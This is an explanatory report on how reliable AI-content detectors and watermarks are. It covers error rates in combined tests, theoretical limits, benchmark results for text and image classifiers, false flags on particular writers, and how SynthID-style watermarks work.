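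The note gives expected results for 100,000 people, 1% of whom have HIV. Requiring three positive tests instead of two would cut the number of people wrongly diagnosed with HIV from about 47 to about one. The third test would raise missed infections from 10 to 12 and leave more people with an unclear result who must come back. It would add less than half a percent to the cost, because only people with two positive results take it.

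A second detector would also raise the share of correct flags among the million posts if its errors were independent of the first one's. The platform would run it only on the 19,400 flagged posts. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, it would confirm 9,025 of the 9,500 correct flags and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones. About 99% of the posts flagged twice would be AI-made, but the platform would miss 975 AI-made posts instead of 500.

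These gains shrink quickly when the two detectors make the same mistakes. If the second detector also flagged half of the human posts that the first one wrongly flagged, 4,950 wrong flags would remain, and only 65% of double flags would be right. If it made exactly the same mistakes, the second check would add no information but would appear to confirm the first. Statisticians call this conditional dependence. According to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, it means that two tests agree more or less often than chance would explain once the true condition is known. Assuming independence makes the calculations easy, but *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* considers positive correlation more plausible when someone repeats a test, and suggests trying a range of correlations if there are no data.

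Ali ran three AI-image detectors on 2,000 pictures made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr before mid-2014. Of the real photographs, 20.7% were flagged by at least one detector and 1.7% (33 photographs) by at least two. If the detectors had made errors independently at their individual rates, at least two would have flagged about 19 of the photographs. Nearly all of the shared errors came from two detectors built on the same image model, SigLIP2, which may explain the excess.

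Requiring the detectors to agree still helped a lot in that test, although it lowered the share of AI pictures caught from 95.7% to 69.5%. But half of the pictures were AI-made, and if 1% had been, only about 30% of the flags the detectors agreed on would have been correct. Ali also does not establish whether one detector with a stricter threshold would have done as well.

Shared errors can be much worse for particular groups of people. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, all human-written. The average false positive rate was 61.3%. If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, all seven would have flagged at most about three of the essays. All seven flagged 18. A teacher who saw seven detectors agree would probably have felt sure, but the detectors were all reacting to the predictable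 wording common in second-language writing. Those detectors are now old, but the danger remains wherever several tools rely on the same clue.

Detectors that work differently can avoid this. Visokay and colleagues compared a classifier trained on labelled examples with Binoculars, a program that measures how predictable a text is to language models. They used 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when the web had almost no AI text, so nearly every flag was a mistake. The two programs both flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. On AI-written text, however, they tended to miss the same items, and the overlap was greater between two detectors from the same company. When both programs label a page AI-made, their agreement is therefore better evidence than when both label it human-written.

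To make it less likely that HIV tests will be wrong together, WHO asks countries to try combinations of tests first and choose those that share the fewest false reactions. It also wants a different health worker to retest each patient before treatment, since a second brand of test cannot correct a swapped blood sample. A platform or school could likewise try its detectors together on work it knows to be human before treating agreement as confirmation. A better second test would use another kind of evidence, such as a watermark, the original camera file or a student's drafts. Even different kinds of evidence can fail together. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) warns that two apparently independent signals may both disappear when someone passes a picture through an AI model again.

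The rule for combining results matters as much as the choice of tests. If a teacher pastes an essay into three independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, and worries if any of them flags it, the combined false positive rate is about 3%. In the 2023 experiment, 89 of the 91 human essays were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors. More elaborate combinations can fail too. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a program that merged several image detectors had a false positive rate 9.4 times that of the best-suited single detector. If 1% of pictures were AI-made, 13% of the program's flags would be right, compared with 57% of the single detector's.

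WHO also warns against using a third test to break a tie when the second disagrees with the first. Nigeria's procedure did this, counting anyone with two positive results out of three as having HIV. Patel and colleagues found that the extra tests raised the share of correct diagnoses from 55% to about 95%, still below WHO's 99%. They suspect that testers' errors contributed, because some testers were doing rapid tests for the first time. A moderator who runs a third detector whenever the second clears a flagged post would be using the same weak rule, since a flag from the third would uphold the first.

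### The limit that overlap sets

In the examples so far, the detector's error rates were given. Schnell's calculation showed that, for content without marks, the overlap between AI and human work determines the lowest possible average error. A related result places direct limits on the sensitivity and the false positive rate.

Total variation distance measures how different two sources of text are. For any set of possible texts, an AI system and a person each have some chance of writing a text in that set, and the distance is the largest gap between those two chances across all sets. It is 0 if the two sources are equally likely to write any given text and 1 if no text could come from both, and it equals one minus the overlap.

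The texts that a detector would flag are one such collection. The chance that an AI text falls in it is the detector's sensitivity, and the chance that a human text does is its false positive rate. The difference between the two therefore cannot exceed the total variation distance:

sensitivity ≤ false positive rate + total variation distance

The detector in the main example, with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, can exist only if the distance between human and AI text is at least 0.94, which means they overlap by no more than 6%. If the overlap were 30%, a detector with a 1% false positive rate could catch at most 71% of AI texts, and at most 42% of its flags on the million posts would be correct. A company can always lower the false positive rate by flagging fewer texts, but if human and AI text are too alike, the detector can't also have high sensitivity.

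Sadasivan and colleagues derived an upper limit on a detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random AI text higher than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Decoding the AI Pen* (2024) gives the limit as ½ + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of AI and human text. At a distance of 0.1, even the best possible detector has an AUROC of at most about 0.6, hardly better than guessing.

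*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) draws the most pessimistic conclusion. Developers train language models to imitate human text, so the distance between model and human text should shrink as models improve, and in the limit detection would be no better than chance. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on the distance going to zero. Companies also train chatbots to be polite, tidy and helpful, which may keep them from writing like a random sample of people. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) adds that people write in such varied ways that it would be hard for a model to match them all exactly.

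Their main reply is that a small distance between AI and human writing grows as the detector sees more text. Suppose that 60% of an AI system's sentences have some feature, and 50% of people's sentences do. A detector can learn almost nothing from one sentence, because the distance is only 0.1. In 100 independent sentences, about 60 from the AI system would have the feature, compared with about 50 from a person. If the detector draws the line at 55, it will be wrong about one time in six. In 400 sentences, the expected numbers are 240 and 200, and a line at 220 gives errors of about 2%. In general, the amount of text needed is proportional to the inverse square of the distance, so a distance half as large takes about four times as much text.

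Chakraborty and colleagues tested this with a simple classifier on texts from GPT-2, an early language model. The classifier's AUROC rose from 73% when it judged one text to 97% when it judged two from the same source together. But in *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), every detector got worse as the researchers cut essays from about 300 words to 50. Most social media posts are closer to 50 words, so Chakraborty and colleagues' result is more reassuring for a school or newspaper than for a platform that has to judge single posts.

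A platform could judge all of an account's posts together, for example to decide whether a Twitter account is a bot, as Chakraborty and colleagues suggest. This works if one source wrote everything. It fails for someone who writes most posts herself and has a chatbot draft a few, because judging the posts together doesn't show which ones the chatbot drafted. Sentences by one writer also resemble each other, so each new one adds less evidence than in the example of 400 independent sentences. Chakraborty and colleagues show that detection is still possible when sentences are related in this way, but it needs more text.

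Schnell accepts that more text cannot make the best possible detector worse, but notes that its errors need not approach zero without further assumptions about how human and machine writing differ. The calculation compares the AI system with a single known source of human writing, which is a doubtful assumption because a schoolchild, a lawyer and a scientist working in a second language write very differently. A detector trained on native speakers' writing may mistake signs that the scientist is not a native speaker for signs of a machine, and become more confident in that mistake as her text gets longer.

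## Controlled tests of classifiers

The detector in the example of a million posts wrongly flagged 1% of human work. Tests of real detectors have found false positive rates from zero to more than 90%, depending on the detector and the material. The best text detectors of 2025 and 2026 make very few mistakes on complete English texts that are either wholly human or wholly AI-made. They are less accurate on posts of a sentence or two, and people disagree about how detectors should label human writing that AI has edited. Image detectors can score almost perfectly on one collection of images and no better than chance on another.

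### The detectors of 2023

On 31 January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released a free classifier for detecting AI-written text. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a set of difficult English texts, the classifier caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones, even though OpenAI had set the threshold high to limit false flags. A flag multiplied the odds that AI had written a text by less than three (26 ÷ 9), compared with 95 for the detector in the example. In a class where AI wrote a tenth of the essays, only about a quarter of the classifier's flags would have been right.

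OpenAI warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts of fewer than 1,000 characters, worked much worse in languages other than English, and sometimes confidently labeled human writing as AI-written. It also pointed out that nobody can tell whether a person or an AI wrote a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, because the correct list is always the same. OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

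In the same year, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, a standard test of English. The detectors flagged an average of 61% of the essays. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* notes that the same detectors were far more accurate on essays by American pupils writing in their first language.

Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities use, put the false positive rate of its AI detector at about 1% at launch. Do, who runs an education-technology company, recounts that Vanderbilt University applied this rate to the roughly 75,000 papers it had put through Turnitin the previous year, estimated that about 750 would have been wrongly flagged, and switched the detector off. The 750 is an estimate based on Turnitin's own rate, not a count of accused students, and it assumes that students wrote all 75,000 papers themselves.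 None of the later tests described below included Turnitin, so they neither confirm nor refute the 1% rate.

### Four detectors and six kinds of text

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI) with an open-source one built on the language model RoBERTa. They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, with similar content and length but new wording.

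For their first comparison, Jabarian and Imas found the threshold at which each detector had the largest gap between its sensitivity and its false positive rate, separately for each kind of text. This shows every detector at its best, since they chose the thresholds knowing the right answers. These are the shares of human passages that the detectors wrongly flagged:

| Human text (average length) | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI | RoBERTa |
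|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews (80 words) | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 31% |
| Restaurant reviews (133 words) | 0.8% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 52% |
| Blog posts (199 words) | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 65% |
| News articles (460 words) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 78% |
| Résumés (790 words) | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 69% |
| Novel excerpts (967 words) | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 53% |

Pangram also missed the least AI text. It missed 1% or less in every category except Gemini's restaurant reviews, where it missed 2%. GPTZero missed up to 7%, OriginalityAI up to 4.5% and RoBERTa up to 51%. The three commercial detectors flagged almost no human résumés, which is mildly surprising because formulaic writing is supposed to be hard for detectors. The length of the résumés probably helped.

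Results at one fixed threshold are closer to real use, because a platform doesn't know the right answers in advance. At a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI texts, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed at most 2.9% of the AI texts. OriginalityAI flagged 0.1% of the human passages but missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4.

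If 1% of texts were AI-made, about 58% of GPTZero's flags would be right, given its false positive rate of 0.7%. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 1,992 passages, but by the reasoning Ali applied to 2,000 pictures, its true false positive rate could be up to 0.19%. With the same 1% share of AI-made texts, at least 84% of its flags would be right.

The open-source detector flagged 95% of the human passages at the 0.5 threshold, a rate so high that the result needs checking. Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, report a rate of 6.6% for what appears to be the same detector at the same threshold, on human texts from the RAID benchmark. The two rates add up to about 100%, as they would if one team had mistaken a high "human" score for a high "AI" score. The difference in texts may also have contributed. Either way, the detector is of little use now, because its developers trained it on the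 output of GPT-2, a model from 2019. In the test by Jabarian and Imas, it was little better than guessing at telling modern AI text from human text for most kinds of text.

Social media posts are often shorter than any category in the table, so Jabarian and Imas also looked at the roughly 160 passages under 50 words. OriginalityAI returned no score for some of these. Pangram wrongly flagged 1.9% of the short Amazon reviews and 2.5% of the short restaurant reviews, while GPTZero wrongly flagged 3.0% and 3.3%. Neither flagged any of the short news items, though there seem to have been only nine. If 1% of such short Amazon reviews were AI-made, about a third of Pangram's flags and a quarter of GPTZero's would be right. Pangram made no mistakes on most long texts, but most of its flags on very short reviews would be wrong unless AI reviews were fairly common.

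### Choosing the tolerated error first

Jabarian and Imas propose that before comparing detectors, a school or platform should decide what share of human texts it will tolerate being wrongly flagged. They call this limit a policy cap. A school might set the cap at 0.5%, run each detector on a collection of human texts, and raise each detector's threshold until it flags no more than 0.5% of them. The school can then compare how much AI text each detector still catches. Raw scores can't be compared directly, because 0.9 on one company's scale may mean something quite different from 0.9 on another's.

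The share of AI texts that Pangram missed barely changed with caps of 0.5% to 1% on the false positive rate. Even with a cap of 0.01%, Pangram missed only about 1% of the texts from most of the models. GPTZero and OriginalityAI did poorly at that cap and much better at 1%. RoBERTa missed most AI text at every cap.

The method is sensible, but 1,992 passages are too few to test the strictest cap. Since 0.01% of 1,992 is a fifth of a passage, a detector meets that cap only if it makes no mistakes, and one with a true false positive rate ten times higher could do that by luck. To show that a detector's rate was below 0.1%, a school would need about 3,700 human texts with no wrong flags, and the texts should be the kind the school checks. The web classifier that Visokay and colleagues set to a rate of 1% on test data reached 4.5% on real pages.

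### Essays from before ChatGPT

Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants to a master's program had submitted from 2020 to 2022. The last deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so nearly every flag on these essays must be wrong. Both detectors can label a text "AI", "human" or "mixed", and GPTZero also reports its confidence. The researchers counted false positives under several definitions of a flag.

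| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged, by year | Applicants with at least one wrong flag, by year |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Counting "mixed" verdicts raised Pangram's errors at least tenfold, probably because most of an essay has to look machine-made to get an "AI" verdict, while one suspicious passage may be enough for "mixed". A 500-word essay contains several passages, so the detector has several chances to make a mistake, each on a short stretch of text.

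A school might still want to count "mixed" verdicts, because doing so catches more real AI use. In 2025, Pangram gave an "AI" verdict to at least one essay from 46% of applicants, or 63% with "mixed" verdicts included. But if the school acted against everyone in the larger group, it should expect to include 6% to 12% of the applicants who wrote everything themselves.

Error rates are higher per applicant than per essay because each applicant wrote five essays. In 2022, Pangram labeled 2.8% of the essays "AI" or "mixed". At least one essay was mislabeled for 11.9% of applicants, compared with the 13% expected if the errors were random. The errors therefore hardly clustered on particular people, unlike the false positives that Visokay and colleagues found concentrated on certain websites.

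Small differences in how a school prepares the files can also change the verdicts. Before running the detectors, Isley and colleagues removed page headers, leftover formatting and the wording of the essay questions. This changed the verdict on 1,015 essays (2.7% of those from all six years), 865 of them from AI to something else. A school that pasted in the raw files might well have wrongly flagged more essays.

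### How far to trust the near-zero rates

The largest and most recent of these tests is *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), which used texts from 24 public datasets, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Pangram's version 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687 English texts that the researchers trusted to be human-written, and caught 97% of the wholly AI-generated ones. Its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.04%, but even then about 96% of its flags would be correct if 1% of texts were AI-generated.

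Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model given only a prompt and the text, did equally well and flagged one human text. General-purpose models have become this accurate only recently. In a smaller sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was 55% accurate at judging who had written the prose, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 94% accurate. Weaker models are still poor detectors. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got about 14% of the wholly human texts wrong, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano flagged 47% of academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015. If a teacher asks a chatbot whether a student used AI, the reliability of the answer therefore depends heavily on the model.

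Most of these studies have some tie to the companies whose tools they test. One of Desai's co-authors works at Pangram Labs, GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access, and Karr and colleagues thank Pangram for use of its system. Free access is a weaker tie than letting a company design the test, and any school can check evidence like Isley's essays for itself. Jabarian and Imas declare no conflicts of interest, and they too found Pangram's error rates close to zero. In *Synthetic Sources* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero made a mistake on 200 human texts and 200 texts from newer models. Do mentions another study with no false positives on 160 student assignments. Both samples are small enough that true error rates of about 2% could produce these results.

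Detectors may also have an unfair advantage on public test data, because their makers could have trained them on the same texts. Desai and colleagues checked this with 200 stories newer than the detectors' training data, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction.

The objection that nearly all the human samples are old is harder to answer. Researchers use old texts because they can be sure that people wrote them, but old texts may also be easier to classify. Half of the human passages in the test by Jabarian and Imas came from novels written before 2000, and few current models write like that by default. Dates in a text can also reveal that a person wrote it. In 9.5% of its explanations for wholly human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date in the text as evidence that it was older than AI writing tools. But the dates made little difference to the verdicts. When Desai and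 colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, each of the three strongest models they tried changed at most four of its verdicts on who wrote the prose, no more than when they ran the same prompt again.

People may write differently in 2026 than they did in 2019, for example if they pick up phrases from chatbots. Desai and colleagues looked at 812 news articles that were newer than all the models and that Pangram classified as human. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of them. Its false positive rate may be higher on new text, or Pangram may have missed a few AI articles, and nobody outside the newsrooms can tell which. Testing the detectors on text that people write now under supervision could settle the question.

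The 9,687 trusted texts were also cleaner than what a platform receives. The researchers left out everything not in English, as well as old web pages with machine-translated spam or added AI summaries. Leaving out those pages was reasonable, since a flag on one may be correct, but a platform still has to deal with them. The near-zero rates also apply only to English.

### Human writing that AI has edited

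Karr and colleagues tested whether detectors distinguish text that a person wrote and a chatbot polished from text that a chatbot wrote entirely. They took 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, half from 2013 to 2015 and half from 2023 to 2025. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash polish each abstract and also write a new one from the article alone, then ran all three versions through GPTZero and Pangram.

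Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the untouched abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 64% of the polished versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. Of the new abstracts that Gemini wrote from the articles, Pangram flagged 97% and GPTZero 84%. The detectors therefore flag polished text less often than fully generated text, but not reliably enough to tell a student who polished a draft from one who generated the whole text.

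Pangram flagged 64% of the abstracts that Gemini had polished. The prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. Those flags are mistakes only if the class or journal allows AI rewriting.

Karr's results suggest that detectors will flag light AI assistance even at a cautious threshold, which Jabarian and Imas recommended to schools in the hope of avoiding such flags. When Pangram's threshold was raised from 0.4 to 0.6, it still flagged 80% of the polished versions of the recent abstracts, down from 85%. Pangram's scores seem to lie mostly near the two ends of the scale, so moving the threshold around the middle changes few verdicts.

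The test by Desai and colleagues mostly avoids this problem by leaving Pangram's results on such texts out of its score. The benchmarks they used count a human text as AI prose once it has passed through an AI model, even if the model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only above a certain amount of editing, so the researchers left out the category where the two definitions conflict. Pangram's 98% accuracy therefore excludes the cases people argue about most. The researchers did judge the general-purpose models by the benchmarks' definition. In the smaller sample, the six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were right on 77% to 81% of the AI-edited texts, compared with at least 95% of texts that were AI-made throughout. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were right on only 51% to 62% of the AI-edited texts.

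General-purpose models can also judge separately who supplied the ideas and who wrote the prose, which is the difference between Karr's two students. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised human ideas in AI prose 99% of the time, and AI ideas that people had put into their own words 98% of the time. Models still vary in this ability, and Gemini 4 Argon recognised AI ideas in human prose only 30% of the time. A judgement about who supplied the ideas would also be a weak basis for an accusation, because students get ideas from many places.

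Tools that rewrite AI text to disguise it make the scores even less useful for discipline. In Karr's test, both detectors missed nearly all the AI text rewritten this way, although Pangram had largely withstood a different tool in Jabarian and Imas's test. A school that relied on scores alone could punish a student who polished her own essay and miss one who disguised an essay written entirely by AI.

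### Which writers the errors fall on

The 2023 findings on non-native speakers do not seem to apply to the best current detectors, at least at the level of English that graduate schools require. Isley and colleagues found no sign that international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, had more false positives than others. But only about one essay in a thousand was wrongly flagged, so a study would need a very large sample to detect that one group had twice the error rate of another.

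Older, freely available detectors are more accurate for some groups of writers than for others. Li and Wan tested nine of them on 5,138 essays from a collection of writing by Asian learners of English, which also includes 73 native speakers. Twelve AI models wrote matching essays, instructed to imitate students of each background. The writer's level of English affected the accuracy of nearly all the detectors, as did whether English was the writer's first, second or a foreign language. Gender and field of study affected only some. But Li and Wan measured overall accuracy, so a detector could do worse on beginners either because it flags real beginners' essays as AI or because it misses AI essays that imitate them, and only the first would be unfair to the students.

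Karr and colleagues found large differences between academic fields. Among untouched abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology, while GPTZero flagged 1% in chemistry and 15% in theology. They warn that applying the same detector rules to every field may harm some fields more than others, and note that texts with many long and academic words tended to get higher scores. But neither detector flagged any of the 152 political science and theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, when authors in these fields presumably also used many long words. The simplest explanation is that more authors in these fields now use AI, though the researchers could not check who did.

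A writer who suspects that a detector makes most of its errors on styles like hers can test it on her older texts, and a school could do the same before it takes a flag on her work seriously.

### Pictures, recordings and video

Image generators leave faint regularities in the finest details of a picture, for example when the software enlarges a small internal version to full size. Many detectors look for these traces. Different generators leave different traces, so a detector trained on one family of generators may miss pictures from another. A detector can also learn to classify any picture without familiar traces as real, including pictures from new generators.

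A second problem is that JPEG compression saves space by rounding off fine detail, which is where the traces are. Social networks and messaging apps usually compress pictures again on upload, and a screenshot may also change their size, so a picture can lose much of the evidence before anyone runs a detector on it.

*Fusion Under Component Failure*, a study of a program that merges several image detectors, shows how much a good score can depend on the test pictures. The first test used 1,000 real faces and 1,000 generated ones. The best single detector caught 901 of the generated faces and wrongly flagged 7 real ones, while the combined program caught 960 but wrongly flagged 66. Because of those extra false flags, if 1% of pictures were AI-made, 57% of the single detector's flags would be correct, compared with 13% of the combined program's. If one picture in a thousand were AI-made, the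 shares would be 11% and 1.4%. With equal numbers of real and generated pictures, they would be 99% and 94%, so the difference is small in a balanced test.

The researchers then tried 80 screenshots, 30 of them AI-made. No detector did clearly better than guessing, not even the one that had been best on faces. The combined program was right on 40 screenshots, fewer than the 50 that one detector got right by calling every picture real. Eighty pictures are too few to rank the detectors, and the researchers didn't know who had labelled them or how, but the drop in the combined program's accuracy from 95% to 50% is still too large to ignore.

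There are at least two possible explanations for the drop. The best detector had been trained on a generator closely related to the one that made the faces, so it may not have recognised anything else. The faces also differed in their compression. In the files the researchers checked, all the real faces had one JPEG compression setting and all the generated faces had another, so a program could have sorted them by that setting alone. The screenshots had no such difference. The researchers did not test this explanation by compressing all the faces in the same way and running the detectors again. Even among the faces, the best detector made more of its mistakes on heavily compressed files.

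When the researchers retrained the combining step on some of the faces and tested it on the rest, its accuracy rose from 95% to 98%. A platform could do the same with its own pictures, but it would need enough whose origin it knew, and it would have to retrain as new generators appeared.

Ordinary software faults can also produce a wrong verdict. On one type of computer, part of a detector failed without an error message, and the same document was rated 100% likely to be AI-made on one run and 2% on another. When the researchers gave the detector a one-pixel image, four of its five scores were missing and the fifth strongly indicated "real", yet it reported a 99.85% chance of AI. Benchmarks rarely include damaged or odd files, but a platform with millions of uploads will receive them every day.

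Detectors do worse on fakes that have circulated than on laboratory collections. The benchmark *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) contains images, audio and video that people shared in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Leading open-source detectors had a lower AUROC on it than on earlier benchmarks, by 45% for images, 48% for audio and 50% for video. Commercial detectors did better, as did open-source ones after training on some of the new material, but neither matched human forensic analysts. Both the fakes and the detectors predate the current generation of AI, so the exact figures are out of date.

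Compression affects recordings too. A phone line cuts off the highest and lowest frequencies of a voice, and several apps may have compressed a video before it reaches a newsroom. Forgers can also alter a few seconds of a long genuine clip. If a detector averages its scores over the whole clip, those seconds hardly change the result. If it scores the clip by its most suspicious moment, a long genuine clip gives it many chances to raise a false alarm, just as one odd passage can get an essay a "mixed" verdict.

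## Tests of watermarks and signed metadata

A classifier infers the origin of a text or picture from what it looks like, so its error rate changes with the writer, the camera and the generator. Watermark detectors and signature checkers look for a mark that the AI company added. They very rarely flag human work by mistake, and for text the operator can calculate this error rate before testing any human text. But they find only content that someone marked and whose mark survived, so they can miss a great deal of AI-generated content.

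### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Several tokens would usually be suitable, and a watermark influences which of them the model picks.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest version of a text watermark. Before each new token, the software uses a fixed formula to turn the previous token into a seed for a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. The model then picks its next token from the green half. The split changes with every token, so no word is always green and readers notice no pattern. The detector uses the same formula to recreate each split and counts the green tokens, so it needs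 neither the model nor the prompt.

A person who doesn't know the formula will choose a green token about half the time, as if flipping a coin. A human text of 200 tokens should therefore contain about 100 green ones, give or take a few. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure how unusual a count is with

z = (green tokens − half of all tokens) ÷ (half the square root of all tokens)

and flag a text if z is above 4. Chance alone produces such a score about 3 times in 100,000. A text of 200 tokens reaches it with 129 green tokens.

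Banning half the vocabulary makes for bad writing, since "Obama" may be red just after the model has written "Barack". The researchers therefore prefer a softer version that makes green tokens more likely without forbidding red ones. The model favours green tokens when many words fit, but still picks a red one if it is the only word that fits. In a test with a small language model, watermarked texts of 200 tokens had about 160 green ones on average, and the detector identified 98.4% of the texts. It mostly missed predictable passages, often human text that the model had memorised.

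*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, which uses a knockout tournament instead of dividing the vocabulary into two halves. The software draws a large set of candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities, gives each a random score of 0 or 1, seeded by the last four tokens and a secret key, and pairs them off. A 1 beats a 0, and ties are settled at random. The winners get new random scores and meet in the next round, and after about 30 rounds the last one left becomes the next token. To check a text, the detector recalculates every token's score in every round and averages them. The average is about one half for human text and slightly higher for marked text.

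Since the candidates come from the model's own probabilities and the scores are random, the tournament doesn't favour any particular word in the long run. Google tested it on live users of its Gemini chatbot by comparing about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. The share of ratings that were thumbs-up differed by 0.01%, well within what chance would produce.

### Choosing the error rate in advance

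A classifier's false positive rate depends on how people write, so developers can only estimate it from samples. The number of green tokens in a human text depends on the detector's random numbers, which the writer doesn't know. A schoolchild, a lawyer and a scientist writing in her second language therefore have the same small chance of being wrongly flagged. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) applies the same reasoning to SynthID-Text, treating the score of each unmarked token as the number of heads in 31 flips of a fair coin.

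Suppose all the posts in the example of a million are 200 tokens long and all 10,000 AI-made ones carry the soft green watermark. With a threshold of 4, the detector would catch about 9,840 of them and wrongly flag about 30 human posts. More than 99% of its flags would be right, compared with 49% for the classifier with a 1% false positive rate.

The coin-flip calculation assumes that the flips are independent, but they aren't when text repeats. If a person writes "Barack Obama" fifty times and "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", the detector counts the same chance result fifty times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. Their formula is also an approximation, and *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that it produced more false positives than the theory predicted.

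A company can also replace the simple average of the scores with a program trained to weigh them, but such a program has some of the weakness of classifiers. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that SynthID-Text's trained detector got much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text and needed retraining for every new setting. *TextSeal* uses a weighted average of the scores instead.

Even a perfect watermark test shows only that text passed through a marking system. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its mark may appear in text that its Claude models only proofread, formatted or translated. The European Commission's guidelines do not require marks for proofreading or translation, so a school that treated every mark as proof of AI authorship would be stricter than the law that led Anthropic to add them. A lightly proofread text should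 carry a weak mark, though, because the model chooses few of the words itself.

### Short and predictable text

A shorter text needs a larger share of green tokens to make chance an implausible explanation. The last column of the table assumes that each token of a watermarked text has an 80% chance of being green, roughly the average in the test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues.

| Length in tokens | Green tokens expected by chance | Green tokens needed for z = 4 | Marked texts caught |
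|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 16 (100%) | 3% |
| 50 | 25 | 40 (80%) | 58% |
| 100 | 50 | 70 (70%) | 99% |
| 200 | 100 | 129 (65%) | nearly all |

For posts of 50 tokens (about 37 words), the operator could catch 99% of the marked ones by lowering the threshold from 40 green tokens to 34. But the false positive rate would rise from about 0.003% to almost 0.8%, and if 1% of posts were AI-made, more than 40% of flags would be wrong. On short posts, the operator has to choose between missing many marked posts and accepting a false positive rate similar to a classifier's.

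Even a long text may carry only a weak watermark if the model had little choice of words. Nobody can watermark a correct list of the first 1,000 prime numbers because every correct list is the same, which is also why OpenAI's classifier couldn't tell who had written one. Dathathri and colleagues point out that the next word tends to be more predictable in larger models, and that training on human feedback can have the same effect, so better models may leave fainter watermarks. SynthID-Text gets more evidence from each token by running many rounds, but each round uses up some of the available choice, so later rounds add less.

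Dathathri and colleagues compared SynthID-Text with other watermarks at a false positive rate of 1%. That rate is useful for ranking methods but too high for a platform where AI posts are rare. They also let the detector decline to judge uncertain texts to reach a chosen error rate on the rest. A teacher could then get one of three answers (marked, unmarked or unclear), and "unclear" is the right answer for many short texts.

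### Finding a mark in a picture

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's image watermark, which uses two neural networks. The encoder slightly changes the pixels of a finished picture, and the decoder scores any picture for how likely it is to contain the mark. The developers train both networks on pictures that they have cropped, compressed, filtered or otherwise altered, so the decoder learns to find the mark after everyday editing. The mark can also carry a hidden message, for example to show which company's system made the picture.

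No theory predicts how the decoder will score an unmarked photograph. Some earlier systems assumed that the bits decoded from an unmarked picture behave like coin flips, but Gowal and colleagues note that this assumption usually fails. They propose running the decoder on a large collection of unmarked pictures and setting the threshold from the results. With 9,999 such pictures and a target false positive rate of 0.1%, the software would flag a new picture only if at most nine of them scored at least as high. The operator can still choose the false positive rate, but, as with a classifier, it will hold only while the collection resembles what people upload. The watermark's advantage over a classifier is that ordinary photographs would not normally contain its signal.

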